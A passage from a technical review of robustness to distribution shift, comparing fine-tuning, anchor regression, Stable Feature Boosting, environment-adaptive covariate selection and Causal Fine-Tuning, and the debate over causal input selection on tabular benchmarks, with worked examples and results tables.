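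They attribute this to which part of the data-generating process changes. Corruption alters the pixels but leaves the relationship between objects and labels intact, so correcting the early layers is enough. Both kinds of change can occur in the worked example. If a laboratory reports the proxy in different units, rescaling that input repairs the model without changing later layers. If the proxy's link to the hidden cause reverses, the input is still accurate but its weight in the prediction has to change. A shift in confounding alone should therefore mostly require changes to the last layer, if the earlier layers have kept the proxy.

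Natural shifts don't come with a label for their type. Lee and colleagues tested two of them: Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images from different regions and years. Target accuracies for each choice of what to tune, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets, were:

| Data set | Nothing | Everything | Input embedding | First three blocks | Last three blocks | Last layer |
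|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 86.2% | 92.3% (1.7) | 95.6% (0.4) | 92.5% (0.5) | 87.5% (4.1) | 90.1% (1.5) |
| FMoW | 35.5% | 38.9% (0.5) | 36.0% (0.1) | 39.8% (1.0) | 44.9% (2.6) | 36.9% (5.5) |

The hospital result fits the explanation, since hospitals differ in how their tissue images look. But picking the best of several options after seeing the results biases the comparison with full fine-tuning in favour of selective tuning, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the layers automatically from the size of their gradients, which could do better than full fine-tuning but not better than choosing by hand. The advantage of tuning only the first block on corrupted images also shrank as target data increased, which agrees with the label counts in the worked example. Freezing parameters reduces the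 number of labels needed, which matters less when labels are plentiful.

Full fine-tuning can also be unreliable. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) reports three runs of full fine-tuning of a pretrained speech model on infant cries. The runs differed only in their random seed but scored 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Classifiers on frozen features remained competitive when there were up to 50 labelled examples per class. The study attributes the instability to damage to the pretrained features. Unstable optimisation is a simpler explanation, because the theory behind the study's diagnosis mainly predicts errors outside the tuning domain.

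### Accuracy lost in other domains

That theory comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning, linear probing (which freezes the pretrained features and fits only a new last layer), and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In each test they tuned the model on one domain and measured its accuracy on that domain and on others. With FMoW, for example, they tuned on satellite images of North America and tested on Africa and Europe.

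| Method | Average, tuning domain | Average, other domains | FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |

The averages cover six tuning domains and ten shifts. Full fine-tuning was more accurate than probing in five of the six tuning domains but less accurate on eight of the ten shifts. The other two shifts were test sets that other researchers had built to closely resemble the original data.

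A network with two inputs and one feature shows the cause. Suppose the correct prediction is $x_1+x_2$ and the pretrained feature already equals this sum, so the last layer only has to multiply it by 1. In the tuning domain, $x_2$ is always 0. Linear probing learns the multiplier 1, so its predictions are correct for all inputs, including those where $x_2$ is not 0.

Full fine-tuning from a multiplier of 0 changes both the multiplier and the feature's weight on $x_1$ at the same time. With very small steps, the multiplier ends at 0.79 and the weight on $x_1$ at 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model predicts perfectly in the tuning domain. But the weight on $x_2$ does not change, because $x_2$ never varies in that domain, so the model multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. In any domain where $x_2$ varies, the model's predictions are off by 21% of $x_2$.

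Probing first avoids this because the last layer already fits well when the features become free to change, so they barely move. In one of the image tests, they moved less than a tenth as far as under ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping early did not solve the problem, even when Kumar and colleagues used the other domains to choose when to stop. Full fine-tuning then averaged 61.3% accuracy on those domains, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

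Their theory assumes that one predictor is correct in every domain, so it doesn't cover the loss that confounding causes. In the worked example, linear probing on $a=-2$ would give $Z$ the same coefficient of −0.4 as full fine-tuning, and would have the same errors elsewhere:

| Domain | Tuned to $a=-2$ | Invariant predictor | Pooled ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=-2$ | 0.20 | 1 | 3.03 |
| $a=-1$ | 0.52 | 1 | 1.96 |
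| $a=0$ | 1.16 | 1 | 1.12 |
| $a=1$ | 2.12 | 1 | 0.54 |
| $a=2$ | 3.40 | 1 | 0.21 |
| $a=3$ | 5.00 | 1 | 0.13 |

Probing before fine-tuning can prevent needless damage to features, but it can't make a relationship learned in one hospital hold in another where that relationship is reversed.

*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) also found that fine-tuning reduced robustness, in this case on biomedical images. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a pretrained network on the training domains with a method that keeps the pretrained features frozen. Both kinds of fine-tuning did worse than the frozen-feature method on every shifted data set. The result only indirectly supports the same conclusion about target fine-tuning, because the study fine-tuned on source domains and the frozen-feature method, which was the study's own proposal, also differed in other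 ways.

Poor accuracy elsewhere does no harm if only the target hospital uses the tuned model and other hospitals keep their own copies. It becomes a problem when somebody moves the model to another hospital, or when the target hospital itself changes.

### When the target changes later

A model tuned to $a=-2$ has a lower error than the invariant predictor as long as $a$ stays between about −4.8 and −0.2, so the link can weaken to about a tenth of its original strength before using the proxy makes predictions worse. If the link disappears, for example because the hospital starts using portable scanners for everyone, the error rises to 1.16, slightly above the invariant predictor's error of 1.

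If the link reverses to $a=2$ and nobody updates the tuned model, its error rises much more, to 3.40. The tuned model has a lower average error than the invariant predictor over its whole time in use only if the reversed link is in force for less than a quarter of the cases.

A few labels would reveal this reversal, but monitoring the inputs would not, because the reversal leaves their distribution unchanged. The average squared error would rise from about 0.2 to about 3.4, and ten newly labelled cases would nearly always be enough to detect the increase.

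The hospital could then fine-tune again, but cases from before the reversal would offset the new ones. With equal numbers of each, $Z$ would get no weight. To benefit from the proxy again, the hospital would have to discard the old cases, give them less weight or wait until the new ones outnumber them.

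## Methods that keep part of the unstable information

Fine-tuning on the target domain can relearn how an unstable feature relates to the label whenever that relationship changes, but it needs new target labels each time. The four methods in this section use no target labels, and each relies on different assumptions instead.

| Method | Labelled training data | Data from the target | What happens to unstable features |
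|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | Usually several domains | None | Their weight depends on how large a shift the developer expects |
| Stable Feature Boosting | Several domains | Unlabelled inputs | Predictions from stable features show what they mean in the target |
| Environment-adaptive covariate selection | Many domains | Unlabelled inputs | A learned rule keeps or drops them |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | One domain, plus a pretrained model | Only the cases to predict | The method separates them out and averages over them |

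### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a linear method for shifts of limited size, for which full invariance can be needlessly cautious. An *anchor* is a variable from outside the system, such as the hospital that supplied a record, that explains some of the differences in the data. The method needs the anchor only during training.

Let $r=Y-b^\top X$ be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and $\bar r_e$ its mean in domain $e$. If the anchor is the domain and every variable has a mean of zero in the pooled data, anchor regression chooses

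$$b^\gamma=\arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_e)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big].$$

The first term measures how much the errors vary within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's mean error is from zero. At $\gamma=1$ the two add up to the mean squared error, so the result is ordinary regression. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalise a predictor that is too high on average in one domain and too low in another. One can compute the result by multiplying the domain means of all variables by $\sqrt\gamma$, leaving the deviations from those means unchanged, and running an ordinary regression.

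Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two training domains, $A=1$ and $A=-1$, and a hidden confounder $H$:

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where $H$ and the noise terms are standard normal. The causal effect of $X$ is 1, but ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of 1.67 because $X$ also carries information about $H$. In general the coefficient is $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$. If a shift of size $t$ replaces $A$ in the target domain, the mean squared errors are:

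| Shift $t$ | $\gamma=0$ | $\gamma=1$ (ordinary regression) | $\gamma=5$ | $\gamma\to\infty$ (causal effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 28.00 | 14.33 | 6.06 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error at every shift, but it is the best of the four only for large shifts. The predictor with $\gamma=5$ has lower error than the causal one for shifts up to about 3.5.

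The main theorem explains what $\gamma$ means. It assumes a linear model in which domains differ only by amounts added to the variables, while all coefficients stay the same. For any $b$, the objective then equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\bar r_e)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\bar r_e^{\,2}\big]=\sup_{v\in C^\gamma}\mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-b^\top X)^2\big].$$

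The set $C^\gamma$ contains shifts in the directions in which the training domains differ, up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical size of the shifts in training. In the example, $\gamma=5$ covers shifts of up to 2.24. The shifts may act on the inputs, the outcome or the hidden variables, so the guarantee holds even when no invariant predictor exists.

The penalty can therefore raise or lower the weight on a proxy, depending on how the training domains differ. The table below gives the coefficient on $Z$ in the earlier worked example, where $Y=X+U$ and $Z=aU+N$. In the first two rows, $a=2$ and one variable has mean 1 in one training hospital and $-1$ in the other. In the third row, $a$ is 1, 2 and 3 in the three training domains, as before.

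| What differs between the training hospitals | $\gamma=1$ | $\gamma=5$ | $\gamma\to\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the hidden cause $U$ | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the proxy's own noise $N$ | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Strength of the link $a$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A larger $\gamma$ gives the proxy more weight when hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, because the proxy tracks that difference, and less weight when they differ in how they record the proxy.

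In the third row the penalty has no effect. Every variable has a mean of zero in every domain, so the mean error is zero whatever the coefficient on $Z$. Anchor regression therefore returns the same predictor as ERM for every $\gamma$, with the same error of 3.03 at $a=-2$. If $U$ had a nonzero mean, a change in $a$ would change the mean of $Z$ and the penalty would have an effect, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover a reversed link because the theorem treats $a$ as a fixed coefficient.

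A diagnostic that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose is also unreliable if coefficients can change between domains. In their framework, agreement between anchor regression and ordinary regression indicates that the relationship is unconfounded and the coefficients are causal. In the third row the two regressions agree exactly, although $Z$ has no effect on the outcome.

Choosing $\gamma$ requires a judgement about future shifts, because held-out training domains contain only shifts that have already occurred. In the two applications of Zuo and Wang described below, cross-validation over training domains selected $\gamma=1$ for bike rentals and $\gamma=0.5$ for incomes. Neither value gives more protection than ordinary regression, and the resulting errors were nearly the same as for that method.

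### Pseudo-labels from stable features

A model that predicts fairly well from stable features can provide rough labels in a new domain. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use these *pseudo-labels* to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns stable features $S$ and unstable features $V$ from several labelled domains, using IRM or a similar penalty to encourage stability. It then adapts to the target domain using unlabelled inputs.

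The theory has three conditions:

- $P(Y\mid S)$ is the same in the target as in training.
- $S$ carries some information about $Y$ in the target.
- $S$ and $V$ are independent given $Y$ within each domain.

In the pneumonia case, the third condition would mean that among patients with pneumonia, lung shadows are equally common in images with and without the marks of a portable scanner, and that the same is true among patients without pneumonia. The pseudo-labels then contain mistakes, but among patients with the same true label, the mistakes are unrelated to $V$. They weaken the apparent link between $V$ and $Y$ by a known amount, so the method can correct for them.

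For a yes-or-no outcome, the method takes the predicted probability $P(Y=1\mid S)$ as the pseudo-label $\hat Y$ of each target case. It fits a second model that predicts $\hat Y$ from $V$, and corrects the result with

$$P(Y=1\mid V)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat Y\mid V]+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the average pseudo-label among true positives, and $\epsilon_0$ is 1 minus the average among true negatives. Both can be estimated without labels if the stable predictor is well calibrated. The last step combines the two predictions:

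$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid S,V)=\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid S)+\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid V)-\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1),$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds.

For example, suppose that half of the patients at the target hospital have pneumonia, and that the lung shadow gives the right answer for 75% of patients with pneumonia and 75% of those without it. Half of the images have scanner marks, and pneumonia is present in 10% of patients with marks and 90% of the others. The pseudo-labels are 0.75 with the shadow and 0.25 without it, so $\epsilon_0=\epsilon_1=0.625$. Among patients with marks, the average pseudo-label is 0.4, which suggests a weak association between marks and pneumonia. The correction gives $(0.4-0.375)/0.25=0.1$, the true probability of pneumonia for these patients. For a patient with both shadow and marks, the shadow gives odds of 3 to 1 for pneumonia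 and the marks give odds of 9 to 1 against it, which combine to 3 to 1 against.

Pseudo-labels contain less information than real ones. Eastwood and colleagues give their efficiency relative to real labels as $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$, which is 0.25 here, so the method would need four times as many cases as with real labels. That factor is right when the unstable feature is only weakly related to the outcome, but in this example the method needs about nine times as many cases to estimate the 10% with the same precision.

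One of their simulations uses these proportions and training domains in which the unstable feature pointed the other way. ERM was 9.9% accurate in the test domain, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%, where the limit is 90%. On Coloured MNIST, where colour again reverses in the test domain, each step of the method helped:

| Version | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stable features only | 70.6% |
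| Pseudo-labels without correction | 78.0% |
| With correction | 83.4% |
| With correction and recalibrated stable predictor | 84.9% |
| The same, after three rounds of pseudo-labelling | 88.1% |
| Adaptation with true target labels | 89.0% |

Each later round uses the improved predictions as new pseudo-labels. The theory doesn't cover repeating the rounds, although it worked well here. Coloured MNIST also suits the method unusually well, because the colours depend only on the label and so meet the independence condition by construction.

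The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches in which each style serves in turn as the target. Adaptation raised the stable predictor's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points, and the full method was more accurate than ERM on all four styles. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals, all the methods performed similarly after proper tuning.

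The independence condition matters because the method attributes every association between $S$ and $V$ to the label. In the lung shadow example, suppose that radiologists annotate 90% of images with the shadow and 10% of images without it, whether or not the patient is ill. The annotation then provides no information about pneumonia beyond what the shadow provides. Among annotated patients, 70% have pneumonia and the average pseudo-label is also 0.7. The correction turns this average into $(0.7-0.375)/0.25=1.3$, which the algorithm caps at 1. The algorithm therefore treats the annotation as proof of pneumonia and its absence as proof of health. Every predicted probability becomes 0 or 1, and accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

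A violation can also make the unstable feature look useless. Eastwood and colleagues give an example with two inputs that are independent coin flips. In one domain the label is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and in another only when the first is 1 and the second is 0. The inputs have the same distribution in both domains, and the first input predicts the label equally well in both, so unlabelled data can't show how the second input relates to the label. The same problem arises in the worked example, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent, so pseudo-labels based on $X$ are unrelated to $Z$ whether $a$ is 2 or $-2$.

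Whether a feature can satisfy the conditions depends on the causal structure. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are no hidden confounders, unstable features that add information must be effects of the outcome. The method therefore suits symptoms better than proxies for hidden causes. For example, the conditions may hold for a new blood test that responds to a disease but not for a scanner mark that reflects severity.

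They do report one success where the condition appears to fail, in a second simulation where the unstable input depends directly on the stable one. The method reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 74.9% from its stable predictor. This result doesn't show that the method tolerates violations, although they suggest that the violation is weak in the test domain or that a weaker condition is enough. The unstable input records, with some errors, whether the label and the stable input differ, so a network that receives both inputs can combine them into a feature that depends only on the label and independent noise. This combined feature meets the condition exactly.

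The method can also fail because the predictor it treats as stable isn't. IRM often fails to find a stable predictor, and even a real lung shadow isn't a stable feature in this sense if pneumonia is much rarer at the target hospital. Both the pseudo-labels and the correction are then wrong.

### Environment-adaptive covariate selection

Zuo and Wang developed environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS) to decide whether a proxy is still worth using in the target domain. EACS doesn't relearn what the proxy means. It looks for signs in the unlabelled inputs that the proxy has become unreliable, and learns from many labelled training domains which signs matter. The basic version works as follows:

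1. Fit a separate predictor to the pooled training data for each candidate subset of the inputs.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training domain, for example by their means, standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training domain.
4. Train a selector that maps the summary to one predictor, or to a weighted average of several, so that the average error is as low as possible.
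5. In the target domain, compute the same summary and apply the selector.

For problems with many inputs, a second version trains one predictor together with a network that uses the domain's summary to set a weight between 0 and 1 for each input.

In the basic version, the selector's error approaches that of the best selector of its type as the numbers of training domains and examples per domain grow. This requires the target domain to come from the same population as the training domains. Some training domains must also disrupt the proxy, or the selector cannot learn when to drop it.

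Zuo and Wang first tried EACS in the proxy simulation described earlier, in which the mean of the hidden cause changes or one of the inputs gets noisier. Across all test domains, the mean squared error was 2.11 for EACS, 2.29 for the model that always used the proxy and 3.38 for the model that never used it. With few training domains and a very noisy outcome, EACS had a higher error than the model that always used the proxy (2.80 against 2.49).

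A *contextual predictor*, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary, had a lower error than EACS in the main setting (1.81). With eight irrelevant inputs added, its error rose to 3.02, while that of EACS rose only to 2.15. Adapting every coefficient is more flexible, but it requires learning more from the same number of domains.

The first application predicts hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed. Each of 730 days in 2011 and 2012 is a domain. The second predicts the logarithm of income from 1.66 million American census records, with 51 domains (the states and Puerto Rico) and 590 input columns. In both, the researchers held out blocks of domains for testing. The mean squared errors were:

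| Method | Bike rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | – |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

On the bike data, EACS had 3.7% lower error than ordinary regression, and the contextual predictor had 13.4% lower error. In every fold, cross-validation also selected a weighted average of predictors over a single predictor. Both results suggest that the inputs' relationships with rentals vary by degree from day to day, and that a rule that either keeps or drops each input captures only part of this variation.

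The gain on income was 0.4%. The difference of 0.0025 is about an eighth of the standard deviation between folds, though a comparison within each fold would be more informative because some states are harder for every method to predict. Zuo and Wang call the differences small.

The income data also show the risk of adapting too freely. Replacing the learned summaries with fixed ones raised the contextual predictor's error to 1.18, mostly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states. The contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for ordinary regression. EACS degrades less because it can only reweight inputs and does not extrapolate their coefficients.

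No selector can work if two shifts look the same in the inputs but call for different choices. Zuo and Wang demonstrate this with the model from their simulation, where $Z=U-X+\eta$. Adding noise to the hidden cause $U$ or to the proxy $Z$ has exactly the same effect on the distribution of $X$ and $Z$. But only the first also affects the outcome. With added noise of variance 8 and a coefficient of $1/2$ on $Z$, the errors are:

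| Where the noise is added | $X$ alone | $X$ and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause $U$ | 10 | 3.5 |
| Proxy $Z$ | 2 | 3.5 |

A rule that uses only the inputs has to make the same choice in both domains, so it is wrong in one of them. In simulations with both shifts, the error of EACS was between those of the two fixed models. The contextual predictor has the same limit. For linear models, Zuo and Wang prove that the inputs' means and covariances identify the best subset if any two shifts that change those quantities in the same way also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and its covariance with the inputs. Whether this condition holds in practice depends on which shifts can occur, and that can't be determined from unlabelled data.

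A few labelled target cases would often be enough to distinguish errors as different as 10 and 3.5. Labels are even more useful when the proxy's link reverses, because EACS can then at best drop the proxy. In the worked example at $a=-2$, dropping it gives an error of 1, while target fine-tuning reaches 0.20.

### Causal Fine-Tuning

The three methods above need training data from several domains, or at least a variable that records differences within the data. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to work with only a single labelled domain and a pretrained language model, which they treat as a second source of information about what is stable. In the terms used here, the method is source fine-tuning.

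Yu and colleagues' motivating example is a hidden confounder that links a review's source to its sentiment. If most Amazon reviews in the training data are positive, a model may learn to treat any sign of Amazon as evidence that a review is positive, and then fail when most new Amazon reviews are negative. Yu and colleagues want to predict $p(y\mid do(x))$, the probability of label $y$ if someone set the text to $x$, so that the text carried no information about the hidden confounder. This can't be computed from $x$ and $y$ alone without further assumptions.

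They assume that the text gives rise to a stable component $C$ and to local features $L$ taken from an early layer of the network. They also use two representations of the text, one from the original pretrained model and one from the fine-tuned model. The main assumptions are:

- The two representations depend on each other only through $C$.
- A change of domain affects only a separate, unstable component of the fine-tuned representation.
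- $L$ influences the label only through $C$, although a hidden confounder may also link $L$ to the label.

Under these assumptions, one can remove the confounding by averaging over the local features:

$$p(y\mid do(x))=\sum_{L'}p(y\mid L',C)\,p(L').$$

The sum runs over the local features of other texts, so a review's own local features affect its prediction only through $C$. Although the method models unstable information separately, it therefore discards most of that information when it predicts, much as IRM does.

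Yu and colleagues fine-tune one copy of the language model BERT and keep another frozen. They train $C$ to be similar for both copies while still varying between texts. They compute $L$ from the word embeddings, and approximate the sum by swapping local features among the texts in a batch 20 times and averaging the predictions.

The two tests inject a false clue into Amazon and Yelp reviews. In one, strings such as "amazon.xxx" mark the source of the review. The clue agrees with the label in 90% of the training data, and in 90% down to 10% of the test data. The average F1 scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

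| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| Classifier on $C$ alone | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| Classifier on $L$ alone | 89.8 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 12.6 |

Causal Fine-Tuning was clearly better than ordinary fine-tuning under large shifts, but it had only a small advantage over weight averaging, which averages the network's weights from several points in training. In the significance tests that Yu and colleagues report, Causal Fine-Tuning was significantly worse than weight averaging at the 90% setting, and the two did not differ significantly at 70% or 50%.

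In the other test, the false clue was a suffix on the words "the" and "and". Weight averaging did better than Causal Fine-Tuning in every shifted setting, scoring 59.8 against 56.4 on Amazon reviews when the clue matched the label in 10% of cases. Causal Fine-Tuning did slightly better only when the researchers made the injected clue four or eight times as strong. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared with about 7,000 training reviews per class.

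When Yu and colleagues replaced the frozen model's representation with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, the score at 10% dropped to 37.2, about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained model therefore contributes something useful, though this doesn't show that $C$ is the stable component the theory describes.

The printed training algorithm also differs from the formula, which requires fitting the classifier to each text's own local features and averaging afterwards. The algorithm instead swaps the local features between texts before fitting the classifier, so they carry no information about the label. The averaged prediction then approximates $p(y\mid C)$ in the training data, which is also what the classifier on $C$ alone estimates. The adjusted classifier and the classifier on $C$ alone did not differ significantly in any of the three settings tested, so the benefit of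 the adjustment itself remains unproven.

The assumptions are hard to check with data from a single domain. The first is doubtful because both representations come from the same text and the fine-tuned model begins as a copy of the frozen one. If the text contains "amazon.xxx", both representations can encode it, and training $C$ to agree across them doesn't remove it.

Some of the assumptions can be tested with labelled data from other domains. If a change of domain affected only the separate unstable component, classifiers on $C$ alone and on $L$ alone would each perform equally well at every setting in the table. But their scores fall by 49 and 77 points between the first column and the last, so in this experiment the assumption about domain changes is false for the features that the method learned.

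Yu and colleagues use their causal model to motivate the training method and don't claim that it describes language literally. They deliberately inject clues that violate the causal model, and they leave the developer to choose $L$ from knowledge of the problem. They note that data from several domains would make the assumptions partly testable. But a developer with labelled data from the target domain for such a test could also use them for target fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model would then learn the reversed meaning of the clue instead of being trained to ignore it.

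## Measurements on tabular and hospital data

In the worked example, dropping the proxy raises the error where the proxy's link to the hidden cause holds and lowers it where the link reverses. Only measurements can show how often each case occurs in practice. Surveys and hospital records are suitable because every input has a meaning, such as age or blood pressure, so researchers can judge which inputs are likely causes of the outcome.

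### Causal inputs compared with all inputs

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models trained on likely causes of the outcome with models trained on every available input. Their 16 classification tasks included predicting a person's income, a diabetes diagnosis and a patient's return to hospital. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt (2023) presented in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* because few benchmarks covered distribution shift in tabular data. Each task has its own domains, which in the diabetes task are groups of survey respondents who differ in race.

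Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research, information from government institutions and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called an input causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. Their wider group of arguably causal inputs adds those that the outcome may also affect, and those that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome. They called an input anti-causal if it is almost certainly an effect of the outcome. The diabetes task has 25 inputs:

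| Group | Inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, former smoking, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (includes the causal ones) | 17 | Obesity, diet, alcohol, physical activity |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

The groups' sizes differ far more in two tasks based on MIMIC hospital records, where 5 of the 7,491 inputs counted as causal and 1,445 as arguably causal.

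For each group of inputs, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, tuned each on held-out data from the training domains, and tested it on those domains and on a new one. In all 16 tasks, the models with all inputs had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, and the models with arguably causal inputs did better than those with causal inputs. Both findings hold only up to error bars, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

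In seven tasks, the models with causal inputs did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone. These models had learned hardly any relationships, so the tasks provide little evidence about whether causal relationships carry over to new domains, but they show how much information a strict selection of causes can discard.

Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy each model lost between the training domains and the new one. The loss was significantly smaller with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. Causal inputs had the smaller loss only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the majority outcome for everyone. The accuracy of such a model equals the frequency of the majority outcome, so its small loss reflects a small change in that frequency rather than robustness.

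Five tasks contain anti-causal inputs. Predictions from these inputs alone were no more accurate than a constant prediction in distribution, and in two tasks they were extremely poor out of distribution. But adding the anti-causal inputs to the causal or arguably causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks. One possible reason is that an input affects accuracy only when it changes a prediction. If an input raises someone's probability of unemployment from 3% to 20%, the best guess is still that they have a job, but combined with other signs of unemployment, the same input may raise the probability above one half.

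Because sorting the inputs was partly a matter of judgement, Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison after removing each causal input in turn, and after adding single inputs to the arguably causal group. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs for each task. Almost none of these variations did better out of distribution than the full set. The exceptions came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. The random subsets that did better there all left out the skill the question tested. That skill is about as clear a cause as any in the study, so the exceptions do not favour causal inputs.

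Real causes can have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but improved them much less in California.

### Objections to the comparison

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that the causal inputs in this study were not stable enough to test the theory. They looked at the three tasks where causal inputs fell furthest behind: income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal showed the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race for income, and age and disabilities for health coverage. Many non-causal inputs showed little or no concept shift, so a model with all inputs had stable information that a causal model lacked.

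Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels are wrong or there are hidden confounders. A third explanation is possible if the shifts describe each input's relationship with the outcome without accounting for the other inputs. In theory, the outcome's distribution stays the same given *all* of its causes together. Place of birth could affect income and still have a different relationship with it in each state if immigrants in one state are older or work in different occupations.

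They also ran a simulation in which causal inputs win. The outcome is

$$y=ax+s\,\mathbf b^\top\mathbf r+\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf r$ contains the inputs they call non-causal, and $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. They trained with $s=1$ and tested with $s=1$ and $s=-1$. The model with all inputs had the lower error in the first test and the model with only $x$ in the second. If the inputs in $\mathbf r$ are independent of $x$ and each other and have variance 1, the errors follow directly. The model with only $x$ has an error of $1+\|\mathbf b\|^2$ in both tests, while the other model has an error of 1 when nothing changes and $1+4\|\mathbf b\|^2$ after the reversal.

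The simulation shows the danger of a reversed relationship, as does the domain $a=-2$ in the worked example. It is less informative about causes, because $\mathbf r$ appears in the equation that produces $y$ and is therefore a cause itself. It also does not show that such reversals occur in the 16 tasks. Machlanski and colleagues attribute the result of Nastl and Hardt to the lack of concept shift in the non-causal inputs.

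Nastl and Hardt had anticipated much of this criticism. They described their groups as approximations, accepted that a hidden confounder might link the causal inputs to the outcome, and ran simulations in which causal inputs did better only after a strong shift. They doubted that the theory's assumptions hold in data of this kind, though they did not dispute the theory itself, and they asked its supporters for real benchmarks on which causal methods succeed. They suggested two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

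The disagreement is therefore mainly about what the study tested. The study found that asking experts which inputs are causes and discarding the rest, as a developer might, reduced accuracy. It did not compare a truly invariant predictor with an unrestricted one, because the causal inputs were incomplete and their relationships with the outcome shifted.

Nastl and Hardt also propose a theoretical reason to use all inputs. They write that if the domains are positive reweightings of one another, the most accurate classifier in one domain is also the most accurate in the others. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but it can fail if they also depend on the outcome. For example, the lung shadow meant a 72% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai but 6% at the NIH, so the best prediction changes from ill to healthy.

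### IRM on the same tasks

IRM learns a representation, so it might do better than selecting inputs by hand, which is a crude way to seek invariance. However, Nastl and Hardt report that Gardner and colleagues found no method for unseen domains that systematically outperformed ERM on TableShift.

IRM and similar methods need at least two training domains with enough data, which eight of the 16 tasks provide. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on these eight tasks. None of the five methods improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal inputs in any of the tasks. IRM's accuracy was usually between that of ordinary models trained on the causal inputs and that of those trained on the arguably causal inputs. Nastl and Hardt suggest that IRM may have recovered features similar to those they selected, or that it had little predictive power.

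Reddy and colleagues, whose information-theoretic argument appeared earlier, ran a further comparison on TableShift data. It included XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and an ordinary neural network. Both of these use ERM. The other methods were IRM, VREx (the penalty on differences in error between domains) and Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training domain. The average accuracies in per cent were:

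| Method | In distribution, all inputs | Out of distribution, causal inputs | Out of distribution, arguably causal | Out of distribution, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
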